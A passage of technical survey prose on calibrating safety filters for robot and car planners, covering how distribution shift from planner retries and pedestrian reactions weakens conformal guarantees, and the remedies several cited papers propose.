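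The filter can shift the mixture further, because the planner tries something else after each refusal. The filter blocks the hazards it recognizes, so any that the planner carries out come from the filter's blind spot. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's proposals for future work. Cao and Bansal note a related problem with their own calibration, since filtered robots perform recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration data.

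Other people can also react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. Its designers record pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and calculate how far the pedestrians stray from the prediction. The car can then use this distance to drive more boldly, but pedestrians behave differently in front of a bolder car, so the distance may no longer be right.

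To address this, they change the policy in small steps, collecting new data and recalibrating after each one. Before each change, they widen the safety distance by a bound on how much the new policy could alter the pedestrian's path. Such a bound requires an assumption about how strongly people react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset from one policy to the next.

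Another remedy is to calibrate the filter to a stricter limit than the target miss rate. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses a result that lets a designer who can bound the total variation distance between the old and new distributions subtract that bound from the allowed miss rate. To keep misses below 2% despite a shift of up to 1%, the filter has to meet a 1% limit on the calibration data. On the planner's representation in the maze, that would raise refusals of safe actions from 30% to 40%. If the shift could be 2% or more, the filter would have to refuse every action.

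*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new policy can shift from one already known to be safe. It uses the safe policy's data to calibrate how much more likely the new policy may make any action. The guarantee applies to the policy the designer chooses, on average over the situations it meets, provided those situations do not change. Because the new policy must stay close to the safe one, it may be unable to use a good action that the safe policy almost never took.
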